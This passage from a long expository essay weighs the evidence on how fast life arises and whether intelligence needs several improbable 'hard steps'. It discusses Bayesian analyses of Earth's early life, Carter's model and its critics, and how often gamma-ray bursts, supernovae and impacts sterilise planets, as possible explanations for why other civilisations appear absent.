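This is 1 when λ is very large and a/b when λ is very small. So the data can support fast abiogenesis over slow abiogenesis by a Bayes factor of at most about b/a. A common convention treats a Bayes factor above ten as strong evidence.

| Spiegel and Turner's scenario | a (billion years) | b (billion years) | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
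| Optimistic | 0.20 | 3.00 | 15 |
| Hypothetical, life within 10 million years | 0.01 | 3.00 | 300 |

The conservative case arises if conditions for abiogenesis last less than a billion years, or if evolution needs at least 3.1 billion years to produce observers. There is no direct evidence for the hypothetical case.

### How much depends on the starting assumptions

A Bayes factor measures how much the evidence should change one's beliefs. The resulting beliefs also depend on the prior, the probability one gave each possible rate before looking at the date.

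Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded in 2002, with 95% confidence, that life arises on more than 13% of Earth-like planets. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, showed that this result came mostly from their prior. They assumed that every probability of life arising in a given period was equally likely. This makes a value between 0.49 and 0.51 as plausible as a value below 0.02, and almost rules out a probability as low as one in a million before any evidence is considered.

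Brewer instead spread the prior evenly over orders of magnitude, making an average wait of one to ten billion years as plausible as one of ten to 100 billion. The date then fits best with an average wait of about 250 million years. For longer waits the fit worsens but levels off, and by Brewer's formula the best value fits only about six times as well as an infinitely long wait. Brewer could not calculate a probability without an upper limit on the wait.

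Spiegel and Turner limited the rate at which life arises to between 10⁻³ and 10³ per billion years. With those limits and their optimistic dates, the probability that life arises less than once per billion years is about 12%. But the lower limit is arbitrary. In their formula, lowering it to 10⁻¹¹, or roughly one origin of life in the Galaxy, raises the probability to about a quarter, and lowering it to 10⁻²², or roughly one in the observable universe, raises it to nearly 40%.

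Such tiny rates are hard to rule out for now. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if abiogenesis needs one particular combination of many parts, each additional choice between two options halves the rate. A hundred such choices would lower it by a factor of about 10³⁰. Modern proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected sequences that do, but there was no such selection before life began. Chemists may yet find an easy route from simple molecules to cells, which would make such low rates implausible.

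### Kipping's odds

Spiegel and Turner had to guess how long evolution takes to produce observers. In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, Kipping (2020) treated the arrival of intelligence as a second random process with its own unknown rate. Life and intelligence must both arise within the time Earth can support complex life. Kipping set this at 5.3 billion years, of which about 0.9 billion remain before the brightening Sun makes plant life impossible.

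He then compared fast abiogenesis with slow abiogenesis, assuming that intelligence is slow to evolve, which is the worst case for fast abiogenesis. If t is the time from the first oceans to the first evidence of life, the odds in favour of fast abiogenesis are

T / (2t)

as long as t is short enough. The 2 comes from the selection effect. If life and intelligence are both rare events that happen to fit into the same window, life has to come first, so it tends to fall early. It is about twice as likely to fall in the first few hundred million years as a single rare event would be.

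The odds depend heavily on which evidence of early life one accepts:

| Earliest evidence accepted | Age (billion years) | Odds for fast abiogenesis |
|---|---|---|
| Microfossils, Western Australia | 3.465 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Stromatolites (layered microbial structures), Greenland | 3.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon isotopes in a zircon crystal | 4.1 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Last universal common ancestor | 4.2 | 13 to 1 |

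The last three rows of the table are from Kipping's *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025), and the zircon figure also appeared in his earlier paper. The last universal common ancestor, or LUCA, is the most recent organism from which all known living things descend. Edmund Moody and colleagues dated it in 2024 by comparing genes that had duplicated before LUCA lived, and calibrated the result with fossils and isotopes.

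Kipping varied his other inputs to see whether the odds would fall below 10 to 1. If Earth stays habitable for another 1.8 billion years, the odds rise to 15 to 1. The least favourable lifespan gives 11.3 to 1. Even if an unknown civilisation had arisen as early as the Cambrian, 535 million years ago, the odds would be 10 to 1.

The date of LUCA matters more, and Kipping acknowledges that it may not stand up to scrutiny. Its 95% range runs from 4.09 to 4.33 billion years ago, and at the young end the formula gives odds of only about 8.4 to 1. An error in the date of the first oceans could instead raise the odds, which would double to about 26 to 1 if Earth became habitable 4.3 billion years ago rather than 4.4.

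A larger problem with calling these odds a minimum is that Kipping treats everything between the first life and technology as a single step. If evolution had to pass several hard steps, life would have to begin earlier, and an early date would be weaker evidence. With four slow steps after abiogenesis instead of one, the same reasoning gives odds of between five and six to one for the LUCA date.

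The odds must also be combined with a prior. Someone who initially thought fast and slow abiogenesis equally likely should now be 93% sure that it is fast, but someone who thought slow abiogenesis a hundred times as likely should give fast abiogenesis a probability of only about 11%. Kipping's preferred prior puts most of its weight on life being either very likely or very unlikely to arise if Earth's history were rerun. Yet it gives a probability below 0.1% to life arising in fewer than one rerun in a million, so anyone who uses it has nearly ruled out extreme rarity before seeing the evidence.

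I think the early date of life on Earth is moderate evidence for fast abiogenesis. It couldn't outweigh a serious chemical argument that abiogenesis is extremely rare, but I don't think anyone has one.

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) shows that the 2008 and 2020 formulas are compatible. The 2008 formula takes our existence and the present date as given, so only the date of abiogenesis counts as evidence. In Kipping's 2020 formula, the present date counts as evidence too. Brewer and colleagues add a term for the fact that anybody exists, which rules out only rates of abiogenesis so low that life would probably have begun nowhere. They conclude that early abiogenesis does not rule out the pessimistic possibilities.

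Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, disagrees and argues that the mere existence of life on Earth is evidence that abiogenesis is easy. The time chemistry needs to produce life is unrelated to how long a planet stays habitable, so one is probably much longer than the other. Life therefore begins either on nearly every Earth-like planet or on fewer than one in ten. Before life began, Earth was an ordinary lifeless planet, and life was at least ten times as likely to appear on it if abiogenesis is easy than if it is hard. With equal priors, the probability that abiogenesis is easy is therefore above 0.91. Whitmire compares this to learning that you were conceived, which makes it more likely that your parents weren't using contraception.

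The weak point is that nobody picked Earth before life began. Even if life arose on only one planet in a billion, the people asking the question would be on a planet where it did. To count our existence as evidence anyway, one needs something like the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist. Brewer and colleagues show that, under a closely related rule, a person who knew nothing except that she existed would become 99.9% sure that life begins on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. They regard that as far too much to learn from so little, and their own method avoids it by also treating her as a random pick from all the observers who exist.

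### Did life begin more than once on Earth?

A collision with a Mars-sized body formed the Moon about 4.5 billion years ago and would have sterilised the planet. Kipping mentions a possible second sterilising impact about 40 million years later. If others followed after the oceans had formed, life may have begun, died out and begun again, a possibility known as impact frustration. We would descend from the last successful start and know nothing of the earlier ones, because hardly any rock survives from that time.

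If a late impact sterilised Earth, the life that led to us would have had less time to begin, so its start would look faster. Dating the first oceans later would have the same effect. But nobody has shown that life began before such an impact, or that any impact after the oceans formed killed everything. Microbes deep in the crust might have survived, and life would then not have needed a second start.

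All known organisms belong to one family tree, and *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) notes that life began only once as far as the terrestrial record shows. At one origin per 50 million years, life should have begun about 84 times in the past 4.2 billion years. The single family tree is evidence against such fast abiogenesis only if a new form of life could establish itself on a planet that already has one. Existing microbes would probably eat the raw materials, and they have changed the chemistry of the air and oceans. Spiegel and Turner allow for this by defining their rate only for a planet without life.

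All known life shares a common ancestor, LUCA, but life may have begun more than once. LUCA need not have been the first living thing, or the only kind alive at the time. Other lineages could have arisen separately and died out. Some could even be alive today, unnoticed. Finding one would be much stronger evidence that life begins easily than any date for its origin, since our own existence did not require a second origin.

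Restarts also matter to the argument from high hazard, because after a catastrophe that kills everything, a planet can have life again only if abiogenesis happens again. If, on average, total catastrophes strike every 95 million years and life takes 190 million years to begin, life begins before the next catastrophe one time in three. If life takes ten billion years on average, the chance is less than 1%. So if abiogenesis is slow, most catastrophes that kill everything end life on the planet permanently.

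### From Earth-like planets to all planets

The early date for life on Earth is evidence only about planets that resemble the young Earth. Kipping makes this point and adds that such conditions may be incredibly rare. Counts of habitable planets don't show how common those conditions are, because the counts are based only on size and orbit. Life may also need a certain mixture of land and water, a particular atmosphere or some mineral that few planets have, and astronomers have not yet compared the early chemistry of other rocky planets with Earth's.

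Spiegel and Turner point out a further bias. If the rate of abiogenesis varies from planet to planet, most observers will live where it is high. Suppose that life begins within 100 million years on one in a million of the Galaxy's ten billion habitable-zone planets, and never on the rest. Every observer would then find that life began early on their own planet, and Kipping's formula would correctly give good odds that life begins quickly on planets like theirs. Yet only 10,000 planets would ever have had life. In the earlier example with resets and a fixed time of 2.5 billion years, one catastrophe about every 213 million years would be enough to cancel that many chances. That is less than half the rate needed to cancel ten billion.

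## Does a living planet get many chances at intelligence?

Even if life begins often, catastrophes can explain why intelligent life looks rare only if intelligence would otherwise evolve readily on living planets. If it almost never would, there would be few intelligent species for catastrophes to prevent. The most influential argument that intelligence is rare even on living planets comes from the physicist Brandon Carter, who based it on when humans evolved.

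### Carter's coincidence

Evolution on Earth took about four billion years to produce a scientific civilisation, and the Sun burns hydrogen steadily for about ten billion years in all, so we have arrived about halfway through. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, found this odd because the two processes are not directly related. Evolution is slow because living things are complex, while the Sun burns slowly because gravity is weak.

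Suppose an Earth-like planet stayed habitable forever. If intelligence would take far less than the Sun's lifetime to evolve there on average, we should have appeared when Earth was much younger. With a constant rate and an average wait of 400 million years, for example, only about one planet in 22,000 would still lack intelligence after four billion years. Carter found it "hard to think of any particular reason" for such a delay.

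If intelligence takes, on average, about as long to evolve as the Sun lasts, the time of our appearance makes sense. But the evolution of intelligence and the aging of the Sun are unrelated, so it would be a coincidence for them to take about equally long. Carter thought this too unlikely to consider unless the alternatives failed.

The remaining possibility is that intelligence takes far longer to evolve, on average, than the Sun's lifetime. It then evolves on very few planets, but every observer must live on one of them. Those observers must have evolved before their star made the planet uninhabitable, and usually not very early, because very early evolution is even rarer. Carter preferred this explanation and concluded that civilisations like ours are probably extremely rare even if planets like Earth are common.

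### Why hard steps spread out evenly

Suppose that intelligence needs n hard steps in a fixed order on a planet that stays habitable for a time T. Once the previous step is complete, step i happens at a constant rate λᵢ. Because the step is hard, λᵢT is far below 1, so the chance of the step in a short interval dt is about λᵢdt throughout the habitable period. The chance that the steps happen in short intervals around the times t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ is then about

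λ₁λ₂…λₙ × dt₁dt₂…dtₙ

The times themselves do not affect this chance, so every ordered set of dates is equally likely. It is as if someone dropped n points at random on a line of length T and numbered them from left to right. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces. To see that the pieces have the same average length, join the ends of the line into a circle and treat the join as one more random point. Each piece therefore averages T/(n + 1), and step k falls on average at

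kT / (n + 1)

On planets where every step happens in time, a step with an average wait of 100 billion years takes as long as one with an average wait of a quadrillion years, because the rates cancel out.

The rates do affect how many planets succeed. Adding up all the ordered sets of dates gives the chance of finishing within T:

λ₁λ₂…λₙ × Tⁿ / n!

Biologists have used the same mathematics for cancer since 1953, as *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* points out (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). A human cancer typically needs six or seven mutations in one cell, and each would take much longer than a lifetime on average. Almost no cell acquires them all, but a body has about 30 trillion cells, and about 40% of people develop cancer.

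For a worked case, take Earth's habitable period as 5.6 billion years, from its formation 4.6 billion years ago to about a billion years from now. Six hard steps would cut this into seven pieces averaging 0.8 billion years. The table compares the resulting dates with the six candidates that Carter (2007) proposed in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*

| Step | Average date under the model | Carter's candidate | Date on Earth |
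|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 billion years ago | Origin of life | before 3.5 billion years ago |
| 2 | 3.0 billion years ago | Photosynthesising bacteria | 3.5 billion years ago |
| 3 | 2.2 billion years ago | Eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | 2.5 to 1.8 billion years ago |
| 4 | 1.4 billion years ago | Sexual reproduction | 1.2 billion years ago |
| 5 | 0.6 billion years ago | Large multicellular animals | 0.6 billion years ago |
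| 6 | 0.2 billion years from now | Civilisation | now |

The match is less impressive than it looks because the formula gives only average dates. Each date has a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 billion years, so quite different histories would also have fitted.

The time that remains after the last step should also average T/(n + 1), which gives an estimate of n. In 1983 Carter thought that Earth had about five billion years left and inferred one or two hard steps. Later climate models suggest that complex life has only about a billion years left, which points to more steps. Hanson and colleagues use a habitable period of 5.4 billion years. The 1.1 billion years they allow for the future imply about four steps, but the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear imply about twelve, so the dates only loosely constrain the number of steps.

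### How long the transitions should take

Carter assumed that some steps were hard and asked how many. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead started with four steps (the origin of life, the origin of eukaryotes, sexual reproduction, and intelligence with language) and asked how long each should take on average. They left out multicellular life, which seems to have evolved more than 40 times.

In the main calculation, Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and will remain so for another billion years. The four steps are the origin of life 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction 1.2 billion years ago and intelligence today.

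Their prior, like Brewer's, spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude. It ran from about five minutes, roughly the doubling time of fast-growing bacteria, to 10¹⁹ years.

They corrected for the selection effect as Spiegel and Turner did, by dividing the probability of the observed dates by the probability that all the transitions would finish while Earth was habitable. For very long waits this ratio levels off at n!/Tⁿ, so the dates cannot rule out such waits. With the four dates above, the best-fitting waits fit only about twice as well as infinitely long ones. Waits much shorter than the observed ones are implausible, however, since a transition that took a billion years is very unlikely to have an average wait of 100 million.

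The table shows how likely it is, given the dates, that a planet like Earth has more than a certain chance of completing every transition before it becomes uninhabitable.

| Transitions included | Chance above 1 in 100 | Chance above 1 in 10¹² | Chance above 1 in 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 2.6% | 25% | 68% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 0.22% | 5.9% | 30% |
| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 0.03% | 1.4% | 11% |

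Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the average waits for key evolutionary transitions probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude, and that we may be alone in the observable universe.

The size of these numbers comes largely from the prior. After the dates rule out short waits, the remaining range still spans about ten orders of magnitude, from a billion to 10¹⁹ years. A transition is likely to happen in time only if its average wait is near the bottom of that range, and this has to be true of all four. If each has about a one-in-ten chance of a wait that short, the chance for all four is one in 10,000, or 0.01%, close to the 0.03% in the table.

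Lowering the upper limit therefore changes the answer greatly. In the version with three transitions, limiting each average wait to 40 billion years gives a 10% probability that a planet like Earth has more than a one-in-ten chance of producing intelligence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a limit is unreasonably strict, because some transitions may have needed a rare combination of events. For instance, the ancestor of eukaryotes had to take in the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, which now supplies the cell's energy, but only eukaryotes have the machinery for swallowing other cells. A biologist who expects to find an easy solution to such problems would choose a lower limit, and the dates could not rule it out.

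Their result also depends on not counting our existence as evidence. They acknowledge that under the self-indication assumption, which does count it, transitions that reliably lead to intelligence become far more probable.

### Were the steps really unique and slow?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reject two inferences behind the model: that a transition must be improbable if it seems to have happened only once, and Carter's claim that if intelligence could evolve quickly, nothing would have delayed it. They claim to have found a testable alternative, but not to have refuted the model.

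They surveyed eight published lists of hard steps and examined the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and *Homo sapiens*. All five might have arisen more than once if other lineages died out without trace. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found that supposedly unique innovations are concentrated before 540 million years ago, a period from which less evidence survives. He also found that when innovations recur, the groups that acquire them are often small. In his sample, 50–75% of them had five or fewer species.

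The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* shows how easily a repeat of an evolutionary step could disappear. Its ancestors turned a free-living photosynthetic bacterium into a permanent part of their cells 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists had long thought that eukaryotes did this only once, with a different bacterium, and that all algae and plants inherited the result directly or indirectly. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, their fossils would almost certainly not have revealed a second origin.

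A first success can also prevent a second. The first microbes may have prevented life from starting again, and our own species may have driven other humans with similar abilities, such as the Neanderthals, to extinction. Mills and colleagues add that other animals use tools, solve problems and have learned traditions.

They argue that we arrived late because the environment had to change first. They focus on oxygen, which was almost absent from the air for the first half of Earth's history.

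| What needs the oxygen | Minimum, compared with today's level | When Earth reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of eukaryotes | 0.001–0.4% | by about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Animals | about 0.1–1% | disputed, possibly long before animals appeared |
| Humans | 53–59% | reliably by about 400 million years ago |
| Open fires | about 88% | around the same time as for humans |

On this view, humans could have lived on Earth only during the last 9% of its history, and we appeared fairly soon after that became possible. Other thresholds, such as sea temperature, nutrients and the area of dry land, may have controlled other transitions.

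### Does late oxygen answer Carter?

Oxygen can't explain everything on the list, because life and photosynthesis both began without it. Eukaryotes could have appeared from about 2.2 billion years ago, but their earliest generally accepted traces are a few hundred million years younger. Mills and colleagues think that photosynthesis made an oxygen-rich atmosphere almost inevitable, but if photosynthesis was a hard step, that atmosphere could not form until the step had happened.

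Carter had also considered late oxygen in his 2007 paper. He pointed out that if complex life became possible only recently, its habitable period is shorter, but the same reasoning applies within it. If humans could have evolved at any time from 400 million years ago and a billion years remain, we arrived 400 million years into a period of 1.4 billion. An average wait of about 500 million years fits this best, but only about a third better than an infinitely long wait. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues ran a similar test in which the last two transitions became possible only after oxygen rose and vertebrates reached land. More than 60% of the probability still fell on rates that would produce intelligence on fewer than one planet in a trillion.

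Late oxygen therefore removes Carter's reason for ruling out a quick evolution of intelligence, but it doesn't show that the evolution was quick.

Robin Hanson raises a different objection in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He accepts that each transition might have happened only once the environment allowed it. But the gaps between transitions on Earth are similar to one another and to the time that remains, which he thinks would be a remarkable coincidence without hard steps.

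The regularity of the gaps is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. By Mills and colleagues' estimates, the longest gap between the five popular candidates is only two to three times the shortest. With five random steps, the longest of the four gaps would be at most three times the shortest only about one time in ten. Earth's history is therefore, if anything, more regular than the hard-step model predicts. Researchers also tend to choose well-spaced candidates, which explains part of the regularity.

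Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two explanations. He thinks oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the origin of eukaryotes were probably hard steps, but that the planet responded slowly to each. Oxygen built up perhaps half a billion years after photosynthesis began, and more than a billion years passed between the first eukaryotes and large animals. These delays leave less time for waiting for chance events. If they took 1.5 billion of 5.5 billion habitable years, four billion remain. The billion years still ahead are a quarter of that, which implies three hard steps, and Watson himself estimates two or three.

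### Evidence that could decide

The most direct test is to study the atmospheres of other planets. Mills and colleagues expect that many Earth-like planets will show signs of life, and that older ones will tend to have oxygen-rich air. Watson thinks astronomers may find planets like the early Earth, with microbes and almost no oxygen, but probably none with an atmosphere like today's. If the origin of life is a hard step, even planets with only microbes will be rare.

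A shortage of oxygen-rich planets would not settle whether photosynthesis was a hard step, though. Mills and colleagues note that on a planet with a different mass or composition, rocks and volcanic gases might use up oxygen as fast as life made it. Finding many oxygen-rich planets would count strongly against a hard step at photosynthesis but would be only weak evidence about eukaryotes or intelligence, which came later.

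As with the origin of life, finding that a transition happened twice independently on Earth would be much stronger evidence against a long average wait than finding that it happened early. If eukaryotes take a trillion years to evolve on average, the chance of another origin within a given billion years is about 0.1%, so discovering one would make such long waits about a thousand times less plausible. By contrast, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that even if eukaryotes had evolved three billion years ago, the average wait could still be more than a trillion years.

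Geneticists could look for a living lineage outside the known tree of life, and palaeontologists could look for early fossils that don't belong to known eukaryotes. Some puzzling fossils from between 2.5 billion and 540 million years ago may come from separate mergers of different microbes. Finding nothing would be only weak evidence for hard steps, because extinction or competition could have removed other lineages.

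Geologists could also date the environmental thresholds more precisely. If each transition closely followed an environmental change that it needed, the environment probably determined the timing. If the right conditions existed for a billion years before a transition, something else caused the delay. For animals, estimates of the oxygen level at the crucial time differ too much to show which explanation is right.

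The hard-step model also has trouble explaining why we don't orbit a red dwarf. The chance of completing n hard steps in time T grows as Tⁿ, and a red dwarf can shine for a trillion years, about 200 times as long as Earth stays habitable. If its planets were as suitable as Earth, each would be about 40,000 times as likely to complete two hard steps and 1.6 billion times as likely to complete four. Most observers should then live around red dwarfs. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that something makes these planets at least 10,000 times less suitable, and climate models might be able to test this. Hanson and colleagues instead suggest that expanding civilisations will fill the universe before most of those planets have had time to produce intelligent life.

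### What this means for the argument from high hazard

Hard steps may explain the silence without any catastrophes, but only if such steps existed and were numerous or slow enough. The table uses the formula for n hard steps to show how many of ten billion planets would produce intelligence without catastrophes. It assumes that the sequence can start on every planet and that each is habitable for 5.5 billion years.

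| Average wait for each step | One hard step | Three hard steps | Five hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion years | 540 million | 270,000 | 40 |
| 1 trillion years | 55 million | 280 | 0.0004 |
| 10 trillion years | 5.5 million | 0.3 | 0.000000004 |

If intelligence required five steps that each took a trillion years on average, the Galaxy would be empty of civilisations even without frequent catastrophes. If it required three steps of 100 billion years each, about 18 times as long as the planet stays habitable, catastrophes or some other obstacle would still have to account for 270,000 missing civilisations. Catastrophes may also change how long the steps take, as Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall argue in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*.

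If Mills and colleagues are right, the argument's claim that intelligence arises readily becomes much more plausible, and our failure to detect other civilizations becomes harder to explain. Perhaps few planets start with the mass and chemistry that let oxygen accumulate. If many do, technological species should be common, and something must keep us from noticing them. Hanson infers that an extremely large obstacle would then have to lie between our present stage and visible expansion, unless such expansion is impossible.

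Frequent catastrophes could also explain the silence, and a slow build-up of oxygen would make them more effective, since luck cannot shorten it much. If a living planet always needs 3.8 billion unbroken years before anything like humans can exist, catastrophes that wiped out all life about every 150 million years would leave one success among ten billion planets. Catastrophes that killed only animals would leave the microbes alive and the oxygen largely in place, so explaining the silence would still require the much higher rate calculated earlier, about one every 21 million years.

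## How often nature destroys or sets back a living planet

Whether catastrophes can keep intelligence rare depends on how often they strike and how much life each one destroys. To keep intelligent life from arising on ten billion habitable planets, events that kill all life would have to strike each planet about every 95 million years, and events that kill only the animals about every 21 million years. Papers on cosmic hazards often call an event "lethal" without saying what dies, so we have to sort events by what they kill before comparing their rates with these figures.

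Barnes, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood*, distinguish events that leave a planet uninhabited from events that leave it uninhabitable. The collision that formed the Moon would have left Earth uninhabited, but life could still begin afterwards, so losing all life is a reset to the very beginning. Becoming uninhabitable is a terminal catastrophe, because a planet that permanently lost its air and water could not recover.

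Milder events may kill all complex life but leave microbes alive, cause a mass extinction, or end a single species. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) mentions a speculative hypothesis that the eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. If those people had died too, the other apes would have remained, and evolution would have had far less to redo than after a mass extinction.

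### Why it is so hard to kill everything

Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb (2017) asked in *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events* what it would take to kill tiny animals called tardigrades, the hardiest they could find. Tardigrades can survive 150 °C for a few minutes and live as deep as the Mariana Trench.

Sea water protects such animals very well. Tardigrades survive radiation doses of about 6,000 joules per kilogram, but heating a kilogram of water by 100 °C takes about 420,000 joules. Gamma rays also weaken exponentially as they pass through water. Any radiation strong enough to kill tardigrades more than a few metres down would therefore boil the water above them first. Darkness after an asteroid impact would starve plants and the animals that eat them, but microbes around volcanic vents on the sea floor get their energy from chemicals. If a planet lost its air, some of its sea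 water would evaporate and form a new atmosphere.

Sloan and colleagues concluded that only boiling the oceans would sterilise a planet like Earth, which takes at least 5.6 × 10²⁶ joules. To do this, an asteroid would need a mass of about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ kilograms and would be roughly 120 kilometres across. The one that ended the dinosaurs was 10 to 20 kilometres across. A supernova, the explosion of a star, would have to happen within 0.13 light years. The nearest star to the Sun can't explode, but if it did, the oceans would warm by about 0.1 °C.

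Land animals are much easier to kill. The impact 66 million years ago wiped out about 75% of species. Only a few cold-blooded species survived among land animals heavier than 25 kilograms, while about 90% of bony fish species survived. The sea does not fully protect large animals, though. Barnes and colleagues cite a calculation that a nearby supernova would produce particles called muons that could irradiate the ocean to a depth of a kilometre.

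Barnes and colleagues revised the rates of sterilising events using EAGLE, a computer simulation of how galaxies form. They assumed a planet would lose all life if it absorbed about a fortieth of the energy needed to boil the oceans. The table compares their results with the earlier ones. A gamma-ray burst is a flash of gamma rays emitted in two narrow jets, usually when a massive star collapses. A passing star harms a planet by pulling it out of its orbit.

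| Event | Sloan and colleagues, events per billion years | Barnes and colleagues, events per billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | at most 0.00001 | not included |
| Supernova | up to 0.01 near the Galaxy's centre, far fewer elsewhere | about 0.00001 |
| Gamma-ray burst | 0.0000000003 | about 0.000001 |
| Passing star | up to 0.000001 | up to about 0.0001 |

The two figures for gamma-ray bursts differ by a factor of about 3,000, but most of the gap seems to arise because Sloan and colleagues correct twice for the narrowness of the jets. They start from the observed rate, which already counts only bursts whose jets pointed at us, and then reduce it because the jets are narrow. Without that reduction, their figure becomes about 0.000002, close to the newer one.

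Both papers find that these events are far too rare to matter today. Barnes and colleagues estimate that only about one star in a thousand in the Milky Way has ever experienced an explosion or close encounter that would sterilise its planets. Sterilisation was more common when galaxies were no more than one or two billion years old. Supernovae then sterilised the average habitable planet nearly once per billion years, which is still only about a tenth of the rate that the argument from high hazard requires.

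The simulation also includes quasars, the bright centres of galaxies where a giant black hole is pulling in gas. Their radiation can strip a planet of its atmosphere over millions of years. In galaxies with one to ten times the Milky Way's total mass, 5–30% of habitable planets lost their atmospheres this way, though Barnes and colleagues suspect that their model overestimates the damage. Losing 30% of ten billion planets would barely change how often catastrophes have to strike the rest to explain why intelligent life looks rare.

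### Gamma-ray bursts and the ozone layer

A burst much too weak to boil the oceans can still destroy the ozone layer, which shields the surface from the Sun's ultraviolet light. Gamma rays split nitrogen molecules in the upper air, and the freed atoms combine with oxygen to form nitric oxide. This gas breaks down ozone, and further reactions restore the nitric oxide, so each molecule can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone takes about a decade to recover.

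Piran and Jimenez (2014), in *On the role of GRBs on life extinction in the Universe*, estimated how often this happens. They measured a burst by its fluence, the energy that reaches each square metre of the planet, and took 100 kilojoules per square metre as the level that threatens life. Sunlight delivers that much to the top of the atmosphere in a little over a minute. The table gives their results for long bursts (more than two seconds), the most dangerous kind.

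| Fluence (kJ/m²) | Ozone destroyed | Chance of at least one at Earth in 500 million years | Chance in 5 billion years | Galaxy's planets exposed in a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 95% | 99.8% | 90% |
| 100 | 91% | 50% | 90% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 4% | 25% | 5% |

Piran and Jimenez concluded that gamma-ray bursts make the inner Galaxy inhospitable, because planets there have more stars nearby. They put the chance of a life-threatening burst in any billion years above 95% within about 6,500 light years of the centre, where a quarter of the Galaxy's stars lie.

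Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall found other published rates for bursts strong enough to cause a mass extinction, ranging from one per 170 million years to one per 13.8 billion years. The rate is hard to estimate partly because long bursts mostly come from stars with few elements heavier than helium, which are uncommon in the Milky Way. Piran and Jimenez cut their rate tenfold to allow for this. Without that cut, their estimated chance of a life-threatening burst at Earth in 500 million years would be 90%. Because the inner Galaxy has more heavy elements than the outskirts, it is less dangerous than its number of stars suggests. According to *Placing the Solar System in its Astrophysical Context* (2025), the outskirts have gradually become more dangerous relative to the inner region.

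How severe a life-threatening burst would be is also uncertain. Horvath, in *On gamma-ray bursts and their biological effects*, cites a detailed calculation in which the same fluence of 100 kilojoules per square metre destroys only about 35% of the ozone, and says that early models overestimated the damage. Horvath's own simple model assumes that all the ozone is gone. In that model, sunlight kills 90% of single-celled organisms at the sea surface in less than a second, but those about 100 metres down can outlast the ozone loss.

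In *The Effects of Gamma Ray Bursts on Extinction and Survivability*, Sade, Tsarfati and Birnholtz (2026) argue that bursts are much less of a threat to the evolution of intelligence than Piran and Jimenez thought. The initial flash lasts seconds or minutes, so it hits only one side of the planet. They used maps of the continents over the past 540 million years to show that even when land was most concentrated, a burst from a random direction had at most a 5.8% chance of hitting 90% of the land.

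They then looked at when our ancestors would have been exposed to ultraviolet light after a burst:

- Before about 540 million years ago, Earth had no lasting ozone layer, so life did not depend on one.
- Until about 375 to 350 million years ago, our ancestors lived in water.
- From about 300 or 250 million years ago until after the dinosaurs died out, they mostly burrowed or came out at night.

This leaves only 100 to 200 million years of exposure. At Earth's distance from the centre of the Galaxy, Sade and colleagues expect about 0.35 life-threatening bursts in 200 million years, or an average of one every 570 million years. They think that if a burst had killed our ancestors, another lineage would have produced land-based intelligence after a delay of at most about 100 million years.

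The periods of safety are specific to our own lineage, and intelligent life elsewhere might evolve from animals that spend more time in the sun. But the estimated delay shows that bursts are too rare to silence the Galaxy. Sade and colleagues say that bursts could stall land-based intelligence if they came more often than every 100 to 200 million years, but even that would not be enough. If evolution needs only 100 million quiet years to recover, bursts would have to come about every 3.3 million years.

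Even if every gamma-ray burst killed all animals, and evolution then needed about 600 million years to produce intelligence again, one burst per 500 million years would not explain why intelligence looks rare. Intelligence would still evolve about three times per planet on average. Bursts were probably more common when the Galaxy was younger and had fewer heavy elements, and neocatastrophism is based on this higher early rate.

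### Nearby supernovae

Supernovae can also destroy the ozone layer, but only from much closer. *A census of OB stars within 1 kpc* (2025) counts 24,706 hot, massive stars within about 3,300 light years of the Sun. From that count, it estimates that 2.0 to 2.5 massive stars explode per billion years within 65 light years of Earth, which it treats as close enough to cause a mass extinction.

This rate also gives a rough check on the simulated rates. The number of supernovae within a given distance grows with the cube of that distance, so 2.25 per billion years within 65 light years implies about 0.000008 per billion years within one light year. That is close to the 0.00001 that Barnes and colleagues give for sterilising supernovae. For supernovae to explain the Galaxy's apparent silence by killing all life, they would have to be deadly from about 110 light years away, where they deliver about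 12,000 times less energy than at one light year.

The supernova rate varies over time because massive stars form in groups and die young. *Unveiling the Milky Way with a Gaia DR3 census of OB-type stars* (2026) predicts that the local rate will peak about six million years from now, at more than ten times the rate over the next million years. The paper lists six stars within about 400 light years that may explode, but none is expected to do so in the next five million years. The paper uses this distance as a generous limit for harm from long exposure to cosmic rays.

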